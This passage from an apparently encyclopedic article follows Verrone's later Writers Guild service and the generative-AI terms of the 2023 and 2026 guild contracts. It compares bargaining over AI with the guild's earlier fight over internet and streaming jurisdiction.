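Streaming became as important as Verrone had predicted. By 2021, nearly half of guild-covered television employment was on streaming series, according to the Writers Guild of America. Verrone said in 2018 that Netflix employed about a third of guild members and would not be what it was without the 2008 terms. The second claim goes too far, since Netflix might have grown just as fast without guild contracts, but its writers would have had less protection.

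The guild's contract bound only the companies that signed it, so the strike did not ensure that Netflix had to hire guild writers, as The New Republic says it did. The contract mattered because studios already under it could no longer make internet series on non-union terms, and new companies that wanted to hire guild members had to sign.

The studios were right that nobody could yet set a sensible price for internet use. The 2008 formulas dealt mainly with downloads and ad-supported streaming, but subscriptions became the larger business. The guild had to negotiate minimum pay for big-budget subscription series in 2014 and better residuals for them in 2017 and 2020.

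Another argument is that waiting three years would have done less harm than the guild feared. The 2008 contract ran until May 2011, and Netflix didn't release *House of Cards*, its first original series, until 2013, so the guild could in theory have won jurisdiction in 2011, before most of the work existed. But writers would have had no guarantee of winning it then, and the studios might already have been making internet series without guild contracts for years. After the experience with DVDs, the guild was reasonable not to take that risk.

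Writers received $330.7 million in streaming residuals in 2025, about 62 percent of their $535.5 million in total residuals, according to Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка*, a Russian report on the guild's figures. Streaming residuals had fallen from $346.6 million in 2024, their first annual fall, because the market for older films and programmes had weakened. These figures show how large the business became, but not how much of it the strike created, since much of the money came under formulas that the guild negotiated after 2008.

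Coverage gave the guild the right to bargain over streaming, but it still needed leverage to get good terms. August, who sat on the negotiating committee in 2020, recalled that the guild had planned to confront streaming pay that year, until the pandemic made it impossible to threaten a strike. Keyser thought the delay mattered because studios tend to treat a term that has stayed in several contracts as settled. By 2023, writers had more complaints about streaming, and they also had complaints about generative AI.

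## Later guild service, the 2023 strike and his views on AI

Verrone returned to the guild's board in 2013, two years after he lost to Keyser, and stayed until 2022, according to the WGA's 2023 profile of him, *Meet the Negotiating Committee*. In 2014 he ran as a Democrat for the California State Senate in District 26. He came seventh of eight candidates in the June primary, with 3,446 votes (2.9 percent), according to Ballotpedia.

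Verrone was on the board in 2019, when the guild told members to fire agents who took "packaging fees", payments from studios for putting together the talent for a show. Goodman, then the guild's president, led the campaign, and Verrone isn't known to have had any part in it beyond his board seat. The campaign probably helped the guild in 2023, because it had forced the leadership to keep in touch with members. Rachel Bloom, the creator of *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend*, told TheWrap that her old emails showed the guild had contacted her regularly, starting with the agency campaign.

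### The 2023 negotiating committee

Verrone served on the negotiating committee for the sixth time in the 2023 contract talks. The committee had 24 members, according to the Wikipedia article *2023 Writers Guild of America strike*, and Goodman and Keyser chaired it. The guild first named David Young as chief negotiator, as it had in 2007, but Ellen Stutzman had taken over by May 2023. Verrone therefore had a say in the AI terms, but there is no good reason to credit him with any particular clause.

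When asked in the guild's profile how the 2023 talks differed from earlier ones, Verrone answered, "This negotiation is about compensation," and didn't mention AI. He said earlier talks had dealt with the past (DVD residuals), the present (the health fund) or the future (jurisdiction over the internet), while the 2023 issues affected all three.

His emphasis fits the guild's list of demands. A chart from the WGA (2023) shows where the talks stood on 1 May, the day before the strike began. Most of it concerns minimum pay, the size of writing staffs, and streaming residuals, with one entry on AI near the end. The guild valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offers at about $86 million.

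### What he has said about AI

Verrone has said very little about AI in public. His longest piece on intelligent machines is *Welcome to the War of Tomorrow*, the 2014 Slate essay about *Futurama* that he wrote for a series on science fiction and public policy. Its subject is asymmetrical warfare, in which one side is far stronger than the other.

Most of the essay's examples are jokes about Zapp Brannigan, the show's incompetent commander. In one, he learns that an army of "Killbots" has a preset kill limit, so he sends wave after wave of his own men at them until they reach it and shut down. In a later episode, he fights Neanderthals with supposedly unmanned drones that have soldiers inside as ballast. The drones all crash when a woolly mammoth steps on the remote control.

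Verrone thought the overall theme was the futility of such wars, but he warned against reading too much into it, because the writers "just did what we thought would be funny". They cut one line, which explained how easily someone could reset peaceful Killbots to kill again, because it was too nihilistic even for them. The essay, which came out eight years before ChatGPT, is about satire and weapons and offers no theory of the risks of AI.

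His one known comment on generative AI comes from a Deadline interview on the picket line outside Fox early in the 2023 strike. He compared AI to new media and streaming in 2007, and argued that writers would lose control of such issues entirely if they didn't settle them early. He also thought members were even more determined than in the previous strike. The interview's bleaker predictions about jobs seem to come from Marjorie David, a board member who was picketing with him.

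Verrone's recorded position is an argument about when to bargain over AI, and he didn't say what the terms should be. He took it when ChatGPT had been public for about six months and wrote much worse than current systems do.

### From annual meetings to a contract

The guild opened by demanding that AI not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, treatments and other writing that earns a writer pay and credit. It also demanded that AI output not serve as source material (an existing work, such as a novel, on which a script is based) and that nobody use writing covered by the MBA to train AI. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

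The AMPTP (2023) gave its reasons on 4 May, saying that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed "a lot more discussion". According to the AMPTP, writers wanted to use the software without changing how credits worked, which was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. It added that the MBA already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material from its definition of a writer, so AI-generated material couldn't receive a writing credit.

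The last point was a good answer to the fear that ChatGPT would be credited as a writer. But writers had more to fear from a studio that used AI to generate a cheap first draft, then paid a person a rewrite fee to fix it. The old definition of a writer didn't settle what that person would earn.

In August, after 102 days of the strike, the studios changed position and promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI produced part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The two sides exchanged further AI proposals on 16 and 17 August. In a later statement, the AMPTP (2023) said that the two sides were close on AI, that its offer protected writers' pay and credit, and that the guild hadn't replied when asked to identify any remaining holes. The guild named one in its 24 August letter to members, *Negotiations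 Update 8-24-23* (WGA, 2023), saying that the studios still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI to write new material.

The strike ended after 148 days. Coyle (2023) reported for the Associated Press that writers had won "significant guardrails" in one of the first big labour disputes over generative AI. The table compares the guild's opening demands with the final terms in the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023).

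| Issue | Guild's proposal, 1 May 2023 | Final terms, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Literary material | AI can't write or rewrite it | AI isn't a "writer", so nothing it produces counts as literary material |
| Source material | AI output can't be source material | Unpublished AI text that a company gives a writer isn't source material for credits |
| Training | No training on material covered by the MBA | No ban; writers and the guild can still argue that training violates their rights |
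| Required use | Not listed | A company can't make a writer use AI to write; a writer may use it if the company agrees |
| Disclosure | Not listed | A company must tell a writer if the text it hands over came from AI |

The first term is a definition, although the guild's own summaries make it sound like a ban. A studio can still generate a script with AI, but it can't treat the result as a writer's work or use it to pay the next writer less.

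The studios kept a good deal of control over writers' use of AI. A writer needs the company's consent and must follow its policies, and the company can refuse if using AI might weaken its copyright. It can also require writers to use software that doesn't generate text, such as a plagiarism checker. But writers won on an issue the studios had called complicated in May, so what a writer produces using AI with permission counts as the writer's own literary material.

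The protections may have a loophole because they cover only AI text that nobody has "published or exploited" before. A studio could in theory publish an AI-written story and then hire someone to adapt it, as if it were a novel. The companies promised not to publish AI text in order to evade the rule, but the guild might find that intent hard to prove.

### A writer with an AI draft

If a studio uses AI to generate a complete screenplay for a low-budget film and wants a writer to rewrite it, the studio must first tell her that it came from AI.

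The AI draft doesn't count as "assigned material", the current contract's term for existing work that a company gives a writer to start from, so the studio owes her at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for writers who start from nothing. The supplement is $11,542 on a low-budget film in the contract's first year (AMPTP, 2026). If the draft counted as an ordinary script, the studio could pay her for a rewrite instead. Even a "page-one" rewrite, which replaces nearly all of an existing screenplay, has a minimum of only $31,500 on a low-budget film, according to the WGA's summary of the contract.

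The draft also doesn't reduce her credit or the residuals that depend on it. She remains eligible for "separated rights", which include payments for sequels and some control over other uses of an original story. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise her screenplay, it can pay him the ordinary rewrite fee, because he is rewriting a person's work.

The rule prevents a studio from paying a human writer less than the first writer's minimum fee because it generated a draft beforehand. The studio might still save time by generating a draft, and the writer might have less freedom than if she had started with a blank page. The rule also doesn't help writers whom the studio never hires.

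In 2025, Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that the guild had met with each major studio individually and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it. The guild relied partly on what the studios chose to reveal in those meetings. The studios also had other reasons to avoid using AI, including doubts about copyright and the quality of AI writing at the time. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the finding may no longer hold.

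### The 2026 contract

Verrone was not on the committee that negotiated the next contract. The WGA's official list (2025) names August and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel as co-chairs, Stutzman again as chief negotiator, and Shawn Ryan as a member.

The two sides agreed terms in April 2026 for a contract that runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. It keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and also requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train AI. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the deal, including payment to writers.

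Under the full text from the WGA (2026), the new duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence, the AI system is commercially available to the public, and the purpose is to create new material. A studio that trains its own private system on its scripts owes no notice under this clause. The contract also does not guarantee writers any of the money, since the clause refers to "remuneration, if any".

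The guild had other priorities in 2026, including its health fund, which was in trouble because writers had less work and medical costs were rising fast. The deal is projected to bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions. The guild may well have accepted a weak training clause to get this money, although the contract doesn't show whether it made that trade.

The guild has since addressed AI training mainly outside the contract. In October 2026 it joined two court briefs supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the East Coast union now offers members free software that scrambles a script for most AI models but leaves it readable to people.

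### Is AI like the internet in 2007?

Verrone's comparison fits the studios' behaviour well. In both 2007 and 2023, they asked for more time to study the subject instead of agreeing to rules, then conceded some rules during a long strike.

It also works for jurisdiction. In 2008 the guild established that writing for the internet could be guild work, and in 2023 it established that a person who reworks an AI draft is the first writer. Such rules are easier to win before companies build businesses that depend on not having them. The 2026 talks support Verrone's view. The guild had little leverage and needed money for its health fund, but it only had to keep its existing AI protections.

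However, the two technologies affect writers' work differently. The internet was a new way to sell what writers had written, so they would gain from its growth if they had a share of the revenue, whereas AI can do some of the writing itself. Residuals and rules about the fee for rewriting an AI draft don't help a writer who never gets the job. Requiring a minimum number of writers on a series protects jobs more directly, and the guild fought for that in 2023 as well. The studios objected that this was a "hiring quota" that ignored how differently shows are made. Their objection is reasonable for a series with a single author, but it also shows why the guild couldn't rely on the AI clauses alone.

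The comparison is weakest on training. In 2007, most of the companies that wanted to put programmes online were at the bargaining table. AI developers were not at the table, and they had already trained their models on existing writing, so it was too late to settle the issue "early" for past scripts. The studios usually own the copyright in those scripts, so writers often depend on them to object. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to act against what it called the theft of writers' work.

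The studios also had a better case for waiting on AI training than they'd had for waiting on the internet in 2007. A percentage of revenue could have dealt with most of the uncertainty about the internet, but no such formula could settle whether training on a copyrighted script without permission was legal. The 2023 contract left that question open and, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out, only reserved the right of writers and the guild to argue that such training was illegal.

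But reserving a right does not guarantee payment, and Keyser's warning about leaving streaming terms unchanged for too long applies equally to training. The reservation has been through one renewal, which added only a duty of notice, and the guild's next regular chance to bargain for more comes in 2030.
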